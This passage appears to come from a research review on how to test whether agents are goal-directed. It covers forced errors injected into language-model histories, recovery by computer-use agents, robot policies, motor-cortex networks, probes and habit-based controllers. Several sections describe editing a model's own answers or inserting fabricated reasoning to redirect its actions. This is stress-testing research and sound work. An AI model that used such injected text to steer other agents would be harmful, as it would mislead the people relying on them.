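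Both length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and attribute it to how language models learn, since a text full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes. In terms of the corridor example, each wrong answer is evidence that the writer is careless.

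Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. Or the models may have been less exposed to their past, because their earlier reasoning disappeared from the text and they did not refer back to earlier answers in new reasoning. If so, they ignore the forced errors and don't have to recognise them as errors. Asking models without this training to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older information.

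Sinha and colleagues mark a turn correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The experiment therefore does not test whether a model repairs a wrong total, and a model that restored the true total would be marked wrong for that turn.

Serval (2026) tested repair more directly in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning first, processed one record per message and numbered each answer. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Shortly after step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's own answer to 10 above the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps.

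The model appears to have failed to correct the number, but Serval is cautious about the cause. The model may just add 1 to the last number it wrote, which is what the task asked for and works until someone edits the number. The test does show that the model was not checking its count against the number of records in front of it. It could use a correct value supplied from outside, so the wrong number did not prevent it from counting.

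### Copying, distraction and other people's mistakes

An agent may repeat a forced action only because it tends to copy the actions in its history. The cart example can distinguish this copying from self-delusion. After a forced move of −5, a model that infers it is heading for −10 makes a smaller move of −2.5, while a model that copies keeps moving by −5 and runs past −10. The tester should therefore choose a forced action whose sensible continuation differs from a repeat.

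Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured copying in six small language models that called software tools. He inserted a fixed wrong call into each model's history, followed by an error message. Among four possible calls, the probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 before the failed attempt to 0.54 after it. Self-delusion alone does not easily explain this increase, because the history also included the error message showing that the call had failed.

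To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The model was almost as likely to repeat the wrong call as it was with the error message, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the call's presence in the text. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model received the same text as before and made the same choice. The largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger model copied less, so the result may not hold for leading models.

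Wrong answers in the conversation history also influence much larger models, even when the models didn't produce them. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about shapes in space. Average accuracy fell by 37% when the conversation contained wrong answers that appeared to come from the model, and by 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer. A model can reasonably treat a user's suggestion as evidence, since the user may know something it doesn't. A model that treated its own answers as interventions should have been affected much less by them, but the two effects were about the same size. The comparison is rough, because the user made a suggestion only once, while the model's supposed mistakes could fill several turns.

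In a separate experiment with seven smaller models, Nam and colleagues inserted answers picked at random from the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question. After ten such turns, between 75% and 99% of each model's wrong answers matched the inserted one, compared with the third expected by chance. The models were therefore moving towards the inserted answer, not just becoming less accurate in general.

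Distraction can still cause errors that resemble self-conditioning. When Serval placed irrelevant text before every message, the counter that had made no errors went wrong in all 20 runs. The model's handling of the current record changed much less. Once the count was wrong, it rarely recovered, so irrelevant text can start an error that the model's history then sustains. In a shorter version of the experiment, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with irrelevant text and in none when the text came with a reminder of the true count. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the counter failed in 19.

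A forced-action test on a language model can use similar controls. The tester inserts the wrong action in some runs, and the correct action or neutral text of the same length in others. If only the wrong action changes what the model does next, the change is unlikely to be due to the length of the inserted text or to distraction.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies this kind of test to a model's reasoning. The researchers interrupted an agent that was choosing moves on a grid and inserted a sentence in which it appeared to reconsider and name its second choice as correct. They then had it choose immediately. When the agent had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, it switched to the inserted move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. Using neutral and supportive sentences as controls, the researchers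 conclude that the content of the inserted sentence was mainly responsible. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from errors in its earlier answers, but not from an error in the reasoning itself. The agent might have recovered if it had been able to reason further after the inserted sentence.

### Training on artificial errors

Forced errors are easy to produce, so developers can also use them for training. Nam and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning on conversations that contained artificial mistakes. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% on conversations with errors attributed to the model and by 60% on those with a user's error. But the models did not reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

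Training a model to imitate corrections was less successful. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. This brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. Sometimes a model identified its error and then repeated the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between artificial errors and those the model makes itself, which would also explain why a model learns better from its own attempts.

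An agent may recover from a forced action that it would never choose itself, yet fail to recover from a more plausible mistake. A better test forces wrong actions that the agent sometimes chooses, which the tester can collect from its ordinary runs.

### Recovery in computer-use agents

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, forced wrong actions on agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. They started with successful runs and kept only those that succeeded every time they replayed the same actions. They then stopped a run partway and had a copy of the same model deliberately take one or more wrong steps, before returning control to the agent with those steps in its history.

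An agent passed if it returned the computer to its state before the wrong steps. The screen had to match, and replaying the rest of the original run had to complete the task. The replay can reveal differences that the screen doesn't show, such as a changed setting.

When the agents continued with their task, they rarely restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest openly available model in the study, did so less than 1% of the time. When the researchers told the agents to go back and showed them the target screen, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 improved more than models trained specifically to operate computers. Bang and colleagues conclude that the agents have a latent ability to recover, and suggest that training only on forward progress may weaken it.

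Agents that scored low without an instruction may still have corrected their course. An agent that opens the wrong menu may be able to choose the right command without closing the menu first. This would be equifinality, but it would count here as a failure to recover. To test for a goal, the researchers would have had to let the agents continue from the error and count how many completed the original task. Restoring the earlier state is a separate ability, most useful when a wrong step has done damage, such as overwriting a file.

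Bang and colleagues did measure whether an explicit recovery stage helped agents to complete whole tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without recovery stage | With recovery stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The two models that did worse were also poor at restoring earlier states, so their attempted repairs may have done more harm than the original error.

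Some failures after an unsuccessful repair resemble self-delusion. In one case, an agent was supposed to return to a font menu but ended up with a terminal window covering the screen. It then scrolled down to look for Times New Roman, as if the menu were open. The agent may have taken its own attempt to reopen the menu as evidence that the menu was open, or it may have misread the screen. A tester could find out which by showing the agent the same screen with and without the attempted repair in its history.

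## Cutting the feedback and examining the network

A controller and a symmetric sensorimotor model that learned the distance rule can respond the same way to every push, load and new starting point. When behaviour fits several mechanisms, the tester can change the network's sensory input, erase its memory, and read or alter its internal activity. These interventions rule out some mechanisms, but several give ambiguous results.

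### Freezing, delaying or falsifying the input

Suppose the cart has just made its first move, from 0 to 5, when the tester interferes with its position reading. The reading may stick at 5, arrive three steps late, or be 3 units too high.

| System | Reading stuck at 5 | Reading three steps late | Reading 3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Moves another 2.5 at every step | Swings ever more widely around 10 | Stops at 7 |
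| Script | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Spring | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Symmetric model, distance rule | Like the controller | Like the controller | Stops at 7 |
| Symmetric model, halving rule | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |

If the reading is stuck, the controller's error signal never shrinks, so the cart keeps moving. If the reading is late, the controller keeps correcting errors that no longer exist, and the cart swings to 22.5, back to −5 and then to almost 28. If the reading is 3 too high, the cart stops at 7, because the reading there is 10.

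The false reading is usually the most informative of the three because it gives an exact prediction of where the cart should stop and resembles the network's ordinary input. Frozen input is harder to interpret. Some controllers estimate their position from their own commands when a sensor fails, and would coast from 5 to 10 just as the script does. A symmetric model with memory was never trained on a recording in which a cart moved 2.5 and stayed at 5, so its training doesn't determine what it does next. Delays are ambiguous too, because a network trained with delayed input may have learned to compensate for it.

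*DeRail* (2026) replaced the camera images in LIBERO tasks with one constant average image. The robot policies' success fell almost to zero, as it did with black frames in LIBERO-Plus. The arms moved erratically, repeated one movement or barely moved. This rules out a script, but is consistent with either a habit or a controller.

Hiding only part of the image can show which parts a policy relies on. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that hiding the gripper hurt performance most in all six models tested, while hiding the target object hurt it much less. An arm that controls the distance between its gripper and the target object needs to know where both are. These policies may instead have been steering the gripper to the place where the object usually stood.

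Some policies keep acting when their cameras fail because they were trained to. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a training method that hides some or all of the camera views so that the policy learns to continue with its remaining inputs. If a tester cuts the cameras and a robot arm trained this way finishes its task, it may appear to be following a fixed script even though it is still using its joint readings. The tester therefore has to cut every input that carries information about the outcome.

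A network needs to be tested by letting it act, because it can predict recorded actions accurately and still fail when in control. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot policy without the input that reports the arm's own state. On recorded demonstrations, this policy's error was between 0.93 and 1.03 times that of the full policy. But it failed when it controlled the arm and its own movements determined what it saw next.

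### Resetting the memory

A reset doesn't affect the plain controller or the spring, because neither has memory. The controller with integral action loses its running total. If it was holding the cart at 10 on the moving belt, the cart slips to about 8.5 and then returns to 10, because the target is in the formula, not in memory. An agent that keeps its target in memory, perhaps after seeing a light that has since gone out, would lose its goal. A script that loses its place starts again from the first move. If this happens when the cart is at 7.5, the cart travels another 10 units and stops at 17.5.

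Resetting a symmetric model's memory can make it look more like a controller. Suppose a model learned the halving rule from many starting points, so that only its first move depends on its position. The cart moves from 0 to 5, and the tester pushes it back to 3. The remaining moves add up to 5, so the cart stops at 8. If the tester also clears the memory after the push, the model treats 3 as a new starting point, moves 3.5, then 1.75, and eventually stops at 10. If an agent recovers from a push only after a reset, its moves before the reset depended on its history rather than its present position.

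A drop in performance after a reset doesn't by itself show that the agent has lost its goal. The agent may have lost only what it had learned about its surroundings, as OpenAI's robot hand did.

*DeRail* used a reset to investigate why robot arms continue an old task after the instruction changes. Partway through a run, the experimenters changed the instruction, for example from grasping a bowl to turning on a stove, and at the same moment cleared the policy's stored context and discarded any movements it had already planned. The policy π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of runs when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% when it came after 25. Memory cannot explain the difference. The paper attributes it largely to the image itself, since a gripper close to a bowl was nearly always about to grasp it in the training data. A policy trained to obey the instruction "remain still"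 also often went on grasping if its gripper was already near an object. The apparent persistence may only have been a response to a familiar image.

### Arm networks with and without internal loops

If a network has no recurrent connections, the internal loops that give it a memory, any change in its output over time has to come from its input. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) used this in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* to examine a well-known pattern of activity in motor cortex.

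When a monkey reaches, the combined activity of many neurons in its motor cortex tends to rotate. Picture two signals that each summarise hundreds of neurons, plotted against each other as a point that moves around a circle. Its motion follows the equations

dx/dt = −ωy

dy/dt = ωx

where ω (omega) is the speed of rotation. The present activity determines how the activity changes next, and no outside input appears in the equations. Many researchers therefore took rotation as a sign that the motor cortex generates the pattern for a movement largely by itself, much as a script would. Other experiments suggested that the motor cortex acts as a feedback controller.

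Kalidindi and colleagues simulated an arm with two joints and six muscles, controlled by a network with two layers of 500 units. The network received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. In the posture task, it had to hold the arm in place against loads from eight directions. A load pushed the hand about 3 centimetres out of place, and the hand turned back within 300 to 400 milliseconds. In the reaching task, the network received the location of one of 32 targets and moved the hand there after a signal.

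The researchers trained some networks with recurrent connections and some without. Both kinds learned both tasks, but the networks without recurrent connections made reaches that varied more in duration. To measure rotation, they reduced the activity to six signals and calculated how much of its change over time a purely rotating system could account for. A score of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Signals | Posture task | Reaching task |
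|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Joint angles and velocities | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Muscle activity | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The second network had no internal loops, so its rotation must have come from its input. The joint signals are a likely source, because the table shows that they rotate too. When an arm starts to move, its velocity changes first and its position follows, so plotting one against the other gives a curve that turns. Kalidindi and colleagues checked this with a task in which the hand followed a target moving at constant speed. In this task, velocity and position did not have this relation, and the network's score fell to 0.13.

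They also trained networks with limited feedback. In the reaching task, the network received only the target and the starting signal, so it had to make each reach without sensing the arm. In the posture task, the network received feedback from the arm for only the first 200 milliseconds after a load, which it needed to detect the load. They then added random noise to the muscle commands, though none of the networks had been trained with this noise. The networks with continuous feedback ended up closer to the target at every level of noise.

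This comparison shows what feedback is useful for, but Kalidindi and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of feedback, whereas a tester cuts the feedback to a trained network to see what it was relying on. Their experiment with delays of 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds also used a separately trained network for each delay. Longer delays slowed the rotation slightly.

Testers can't use rotating activity to tell whether a network is running a script or controlling movement by feedback. Earlier researchers had found such activity in networks that generate movements without feedback, and here it appeared in a network without recurrent connections, which could only respond to its input. This network clearly corrected disturbances by feedback, but it is less clear whether it compared the arm's position with a target. In the posture task, the training loss included the distance from the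 target, but the network received neither the target nor that distance as input, so any reference value had to be in its weights.

### The monkey recordings

Kalidindi and colleagues compared their networks with recordings from monkeys whose arms met similar loads. The rotation score was 0.41 for the activity of 553 motor cortex neurons from five monkeys, and 0.49 for 219 neurons in areas that process touch and body position. The monkeys' joint movements also showed rotation, but their muscle activity did not. One monkey's motor cortex scored only 0.21.

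The recordings show that rotation is not unique to the motor cortex, and together with the simulations they undermine the inference that rotation implies a self-contained pattern generator. They don't show that feedback causes the rotation in monkeys. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly refute the older view, and they point out that complex activity begins 100 to 150 milliseconds before a movement, when there is no movement to sense yet. In their commentary *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, Sani and Shanechi (2021) leave open how much internal dynamics and outside input each contribute.

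Later work supports the view that the motor cortex depends on outside input during movement. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, built models that combined recorded firing rates with artificial connections, and concluded that signals from outside the motor cortex mainly drove its changes of state during a reach. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* reports that self-contained dynamics could not account for sustained movements in two people who controlled a device with their brain activity. However, the input need not be feedback from the limb, because it may come from other parts of the brain. Cutting the sensory nerves tests the role of limb feedback more directly, and the monkeys without feeling in their arms still reached their targets.

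### Shifting the state and the target together

If a system acts on the difference between its state and its target, moving both by the same amount should not change its action. Suppose the cart's controller reads its target, g, from an input, so that u = 0.5(g − x). With the cart at 4 and the target at 10, the move is 3. If the tester moves only the cart, to 6, the move is 2. If the tester moves only the target, to 12, the move is 4. If the tester makes both changes, the move is 3 again.

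The test needs the separate shifts because a script, which makes the same move in all four cases, passes the joint shift. A spring gives the same four results as the controller if the tester moves its anchor instead of the target, but it does so with the motors off. A habit table passes wherever it has entries, so the joint shift should take the agent to positions and targets beyond its training range. A symmetric model trained on carts heading for many visible targets may well have learned that only the difference between position and target matters, in which case it would also pass. The joint shift can therefore show that a network uses this difference, but not that it treats one of the two quantities as a target.

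Failure is ambiguous when the body behaves differently in different places. An elbow bending from 30 to 40 degrees and one bending from 80 to 90 move the same distance, but their muscles start at different lengths and need different commands. The tester can reduce this problem by leaving the arm where it is and adding 5 degrees to both the sensed angle and the target angle. Any change in the commands then comes from the network. But a network that has learned to allow for muscle length should still change its commands somewhat.

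The reaching network of Kalidindi and colleagues would suit this test because it receives the desired and actual joint angles as separate inputs. Their posture network has no target input to shift, so the tester can instead falsify only the joint-angle reading and measure whether the arm settles off target by the same angle. Shifting the target and the reading together is pointless for systems that receive the difference already computed, as the four-rotor drone does.

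### Finding the target and changing it

In the cart's one-unit network, u = 5 − 0.5x, the tester can find the target by hand. Raising the bias from 5 to 6 moves the resting point from 10 to 12. In a large network, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a quantity such as the target's location from the network's internal activity. They then alter the activity to test whether the network uses this information.

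A signal for the target should stay constant as the cart approaches. An error signal should shrink to zero on arrival and change sign if the cart overshoots, while a prediction error should appear only when something unexpected happens. Altering the activity also has different effects. If the tester adds 2 to the controller's error signal for one step while the cart rests at 10, the cart moves to 11 and then returns. If the tester keeps adding 2, the cart settles at 12. If the cart is following a script, one extra move of 1 displaces it permanently. With a passive attractor, the network's activity makes no difference unless the network sets the resting point, as the monkeys' motor commands did.

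A symmetric model may also have activity that represents where the cart is heading, since this helps it predict the next move. Changing that activity could redirect the cart, as it would with a controller. Successful redirection is therefore good evidence that a represented destination drives the actions, but it does not show whether the system pursues the destination or predicts it.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in simulated mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Among the 128 channels, or maps of activity, about halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 that marked the position of the cheese.

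The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels carry mainly, but not only, information about the cheese's position. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

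Being able to decode a target from a network's activity is much weaker evidence. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies by asking them to pick up a different object from the one they had learned to pick up in a given scene. Probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly from the activity of two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Yet in simulation π0.5 went for the old object in 86.5% of trials and GR00T in 96.5%, so a tester who relied on the probe would usually have named the wrong goal.

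### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. The agent, OpenAI's openly available language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square. It reasoned briefly and chose one step at a time. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and the agent chose optimal steps less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser.

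The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, without making the grids harder. The first three changes resemble a joint shift, since the agent, the goal and the walls all move together. None of the changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. This is evidence against a fixed preference for certain directions or places, but the results are averages over many runs. A stricter test would check whether the agent makes the corresponding move at each corresponding square.

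Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps led towards it. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, slightly below the 75.5% in the same grids without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. If so, familiar objects may easily distract an agent from the goal in its instructions, even if it reaches that goal reliably in plain grids.

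To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe to predict each square's contents from the model's activity. Before the model reasoned, the probe was right for about 70% to 75% of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls. After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next step became easier to decode.

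The decoded maps can help distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from a wrong belief. An agent that wrongly believes the goal is on its left will step left, which is a mistake in the real grid but sensible on its own map. Of the steps that were not optimal in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This figure ranged from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in mazes.

This probably overstates how many failures wrong beliefs explain. In an open grid, two of the four possible steps are often optimal, so a wrong step will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. On average, about 87% of the agent's steps were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately recorded the agent's beliefs, one would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing a blurred map to a single most likely position loses information. A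 useful control would be to shift the decoded positions at random by similar distances and count how many failures those maps explain.

The researchers also have not shown that the decoded goal drives the agent's actions. They ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying it in a single layer did not change the chosen step in any of 456 attempts. The step always changed when they copied activity in all layers at once, but this replaces so much of the computation that we learn little more than we would from changing the grid itself. The information may be spread over many layers, or the model may choose its steps using something the probe did not measure.

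### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test of behaviour or internal activity can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement only shows how well a system fits the model the researcher chose to describe it.

The behavioural definition that Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise is by MacDermott and others. It says a system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, to the extent that assuming the system maximises this function predicts its choices well. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every path is then equally good for finding cheese, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. They concede that the definition may already deal with such cases, since MacDermott and others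 prove that, under it, a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now but not later. Each description can always be made more specific, and the researcher has to choose one. Other agents add a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

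Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A goal may also depend on things outside the system, so a mouse that represents only "something yellow" may be looking for cheese. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They propose that researchers instead study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents.

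The experiment only weakly supports their conclusion. Very different sets of weights can compute the same thing, so raw weights are a poor guide to what task a network has learned. Running each network on a few well-chosen examples would probably have revealed its task. Mini and colleagues examined activity in response to chosen inputs and then changed that activity, which is a much better way to find a goal.

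Researchers who measure goal-directedness can also reply that a relative measure need not be subjective. A car's speed relative to the road differs from its speed relative to another car, but anyone can measure both. Likewise, the definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise assigns a score relative to a stated utility function rather than identifying a single true goal. Two testers using Powers's stability measure will get the same value of S if they agree on the variable, the disturbance and the expected variance. They can then test finer distinctions between goals by experiment. If it matters whether the mouse wants mozzarella or any cheese, they can swap the cheese and see whether the mouse's behaviour changes.

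In principle, this reply also covers failures caused by ignorance, because a tester can score an agent against its own beliefs, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do. But the researcher must still choose which goals to consider. If two candidate goals lead to the same actions under every disturbance that anyone can apply, a tester cannot tell them apart from behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

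## Results for models that predict sensation and action together

The symmetric sensorimotor model in the cart examples is an idealisation. Researchers have built systems close to it, but most still have something that works as a target. It may come from the demonstrations, a condition the designer set by hand, or a prediction that feedback does not change. A tester who knows its source can say much more about what a recovery means.

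### Habits that reinforce themselves

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) describes a robot controller with no reward or target. Repeating a behavior makes the controller more likely to repeat it, much as a path worn in grass attracts more walkers.

The robot's sensorimotor state is the list of its current sensor readings and motor settings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. As the robot moves, the controller stores records called nodes. Each node holds a past state p, the velocity v at which that state was changing, and a weight. The nodes near the present state x then set the motors:

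rate of motor change = weighted average of the motor part of (v + a)

Here a is the part of p − x perpendicular to v. The v term repeats what the motors did last time, and the a term draws the robot back onto the remembered path. Suppose the only nearby node recorded a light reading of 0.5 that was rising while the motor stayed at 0.6. If the reading is 0.5 again but the motor is at 0.57, v contributes nothing to the change in motor setting and a contributes 0.03, so the setting rises towards 0.6. The difference p − x has the same form as the cart's error signal, but any state the robot has visited can serve as the reference value.

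A node's weight w changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 when the robot's state matches the node exactly and falls quickly with distance. With the settings that Egbert and Barandiaran used, a node gains weight only while the state is within about 0.05 of it. A habit therefore lasts only if it keeps bringing the robot back to the states that make it up.

In the first experiment, the robot moved along a line with a light at 0. An outside program drove it back and forth for 20 time units, and the habit controller then took over and continued the oscillation. At time 35, the researchers put the robot back at its starting point of −2.5, and it soon resumed the same oscillation at the same distance from the light. This shows persistence, but the test was mild because −2.5 is the middle of the range the robot covered in training (−3.5 to −1.5). Only the combination of light reading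 and motor setting was new.

A second robot, with two wheels and two light sensors, learned to approach or avoid a light. A simple program steered it for 100 time units, and then the habit controller steered it, starting from a new random position every 50 time units. Robots trained to approach the light kept doing so long after unvisited nodes would have lost most of their influence. They reached the same outcome from many starting points, so they pass a test of equifinality.

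The target here came from the training program. For the direct approach, the program drove each wheel toward a speed of 1 − 1.5σ, where σ is the reading of the light sensor on the same side. This equals 1.5(0.67 − σ), which is a controller with a reference value of 0.67. The habit controller copied the program's movements, much as a robot policy copies human demonstrators.

Egbert and Barandiaran also ran the robot without a trainer, starting from 5,000 random nodes. They placed it at random many times and sorted its eventual movements by eye into five groups. In each group, the robot stayed within a certain range of distances from the light. Other random robots stayed away from the light, or had some habits that kept them near it and others that kept them away. A tester who nudged such a robot while it circled the light might see it return to its circle and infer that its goal is to stay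 close. Starting the same robot from many places would show that it settles into several different outcomes.

Each node in Egbert and Barandiaran's model records changes in both sensors and motors as a vector v, but the controller uses only the motor part of v, so it never predicts the next sensation. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that a later version could strengthen nodes whose expected sensory changes occur.

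*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2022) describes a later model in which a node that the robot stops visiting eventually loses all influence, and the robot moves at random in unfamiliar states. One robot developed two habits, following a moving light and avoiding it. It left the avoiding habit and later returned to it three times. Egbert and Barandiaran chose this run from ten for its variety, and some of the other robots quickly settled into a single pattern. Still, a tester who disturbed this robot during only one of its habits would have learned little about the rest of its behaviour.

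### A habit network that catches circles

In *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, Woolford and Egbert (2022) used similar habits to produce behaviour that looks much more like pursuing a goal. Their controller has five units, each with its own store of past movements, and only one controls the robot at a time. Control passes to another unit when the sensor readings meet a condition that the designers set by hand. One such condition is a reading of at least 0.98 on the central sensor, which occurs when an object hits the robot.

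If a unit and the one after it each meet one of their conditions in time, the controller becomes more likely to repeat the first unit's movements. If the second unit fails, the controller becomes less likely to repeat the movements of either unit.

The robot slides sideways as circles and diamonds fall towards it, and its task is to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. It gets no reward. After a correct response, the object reappears at a height of 100, and after a wrong one, at 300. An object that reappears at 300 takes between 12 and 17 seconds to fall to 100. The robot's units have only 8 seconds before control can pass outside their normal sequence, so wrong responses tend to break the sequence.

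Over 64 runs, the robots caught 37% of the first 20 circles and 97% of the last 20. They avoided 76% of the first 20 diamonds and 99% of the last 20. When Woolford and Egbert swapped the consequences for the two shapes, new robots learned to catch diamonds and avoid circles.

The swap tests which outcome the robots learned to produce. "Catching circles" fits only the first set of robots, whereas "getting an object back into view soon" fits both. The target therefore came from the hand-set conditions and the time limit. Woolford and Egbert acknowledge that their controller acts here much like an outside optimiser, but argue that without these constraints it would still adapt, to different ends. Because the swapped robots learned from scratch, the result shows what the learning process favours. Swapping the consequences after a robot has been trained would test whether it can change its own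 behaviour.

### Changing the prediction or changing the world

According to active inference, an agent can remove a mismatch between prediction and sensation in two ways. If someone expects a cup on the left and sees it on the right, they can change the expectation or move the cup. Both reduce the same mismatch, which makes the theory attractive as an account of perception and action together. But a system that revised every prediction to fit the evidence would never need to move the cup, so purposeful action requires some predictions that resist revision.

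*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) examines how designers give agents their preferences. The agents predict where each possible sequence of actions would lead and compare this prediction, Q, with a *preference distribution*, P*, which assigns a high probability to the states the agent should reach. The agent revises Q as it learns, but P* does not depend on the evidence. The designer has to specify P* in advance because active inference agents generally cannot learn what they ought to do.

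The comparison uses a quantity called risk, summed over all states s:

risk = Σ Q(s) ln[Q(s) / P*(s)]

Suppose P* gives the goal square a probability of 0.9 and all other outcomes a combined probability of 0.1. A plan with an 80% chance of reaching the goal has a risk of about 0.04, and one with a 20% chance has a risk of 1.36, so the agent favours the first plan. But a plan that is certain to reach the goal has a risk of 0.11, which is higher than the risk of the 80% plan. Risk measures the mismatch between a plan's predicted outcomes and P*, so it is lowest when the agent succeeds exactly as often as P* specifies.

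This is one way a fixed prediction can behave differently from an ordinary target, but the difference disappears as the preference approaches certainty. With P* at 0.999, the certain plan has a risk of 0.001 and the 80% plan 0.88. The full measure also favours plans that reduce the agent's uncertainty, so a tester would have to allow for that too.

Torresan and colleagues tested four kinds of agent, ten of each, on a three-by-three grid. The goal was in the corner opposite the start, and only 6 of the 256 possible four-step plans led there. Some agents had a preferred square for every step. When those preferences were strong, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they kept to one route. Agents with a preference for only the final square reached the goal less reliably, and their success dropped sharply around episode 50, but they found all six routes.

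The researchers suggest that the second group might cope better with a blocked route, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a test that blocks the usual route could make the agents with the most detailed targets look the least goal-directed.

### One neural code for prediction and command

According to a popular summary of active inference, when people predict strongly enough that their toes will wiggle, the toes wiggle. Byrnes offers a more mechanical account in *Predictive coding and motor control*. He proposes that a single neural code, fairly low in the hierarchy of the cortex, represents wiggling a toe. The code activates one lower area that predicts how the toe will feel and another that sends commands to the muscles. The brain learns many such codes and discards those whose predictions keep failing, which leaves the codes whose commands make their own predictions come true.

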